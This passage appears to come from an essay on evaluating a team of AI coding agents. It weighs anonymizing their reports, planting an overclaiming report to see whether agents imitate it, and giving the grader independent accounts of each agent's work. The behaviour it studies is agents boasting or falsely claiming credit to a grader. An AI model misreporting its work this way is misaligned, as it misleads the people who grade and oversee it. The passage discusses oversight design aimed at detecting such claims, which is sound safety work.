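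If boasts spread in the same way, one coder's well-received report could change every later report, including those in the anonymous runs. The shop should keep separate notes for each version, or assign whole groups of agents to a version and count each group once. It could also test directly whether boasts spread by planting an old report that overclaims, with a high mark, a low mark or none, and checking how many agents imitate it.

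Anonymity also removes useful information. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that agents in a debate often adopt a view because it is a peer's or, less often, keep one because it is their own. Hiding who gave each answer made the agents weigh the answers equally and reduced this bias. Equal weights help if names are misleading, but they hurt if one agent knows more than the others, as the checker does about faults. This is another reason to hide names only from the grader.

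Without names, the grader also can't tell which agent to replace if the currency conversion fails, so later jobs may suffer even if this one went better. The shop could instead keep the names and tell the coder that the grader will ignore whatever the agents write about themselves and will see an independent account of each agent's contribution, drawn from reruns and the version history. The coder then gains nothing by boasting, but it still gains by doing more useful work, so this version tests for false claims and wasted effort, not for every kind of credit-seeking.
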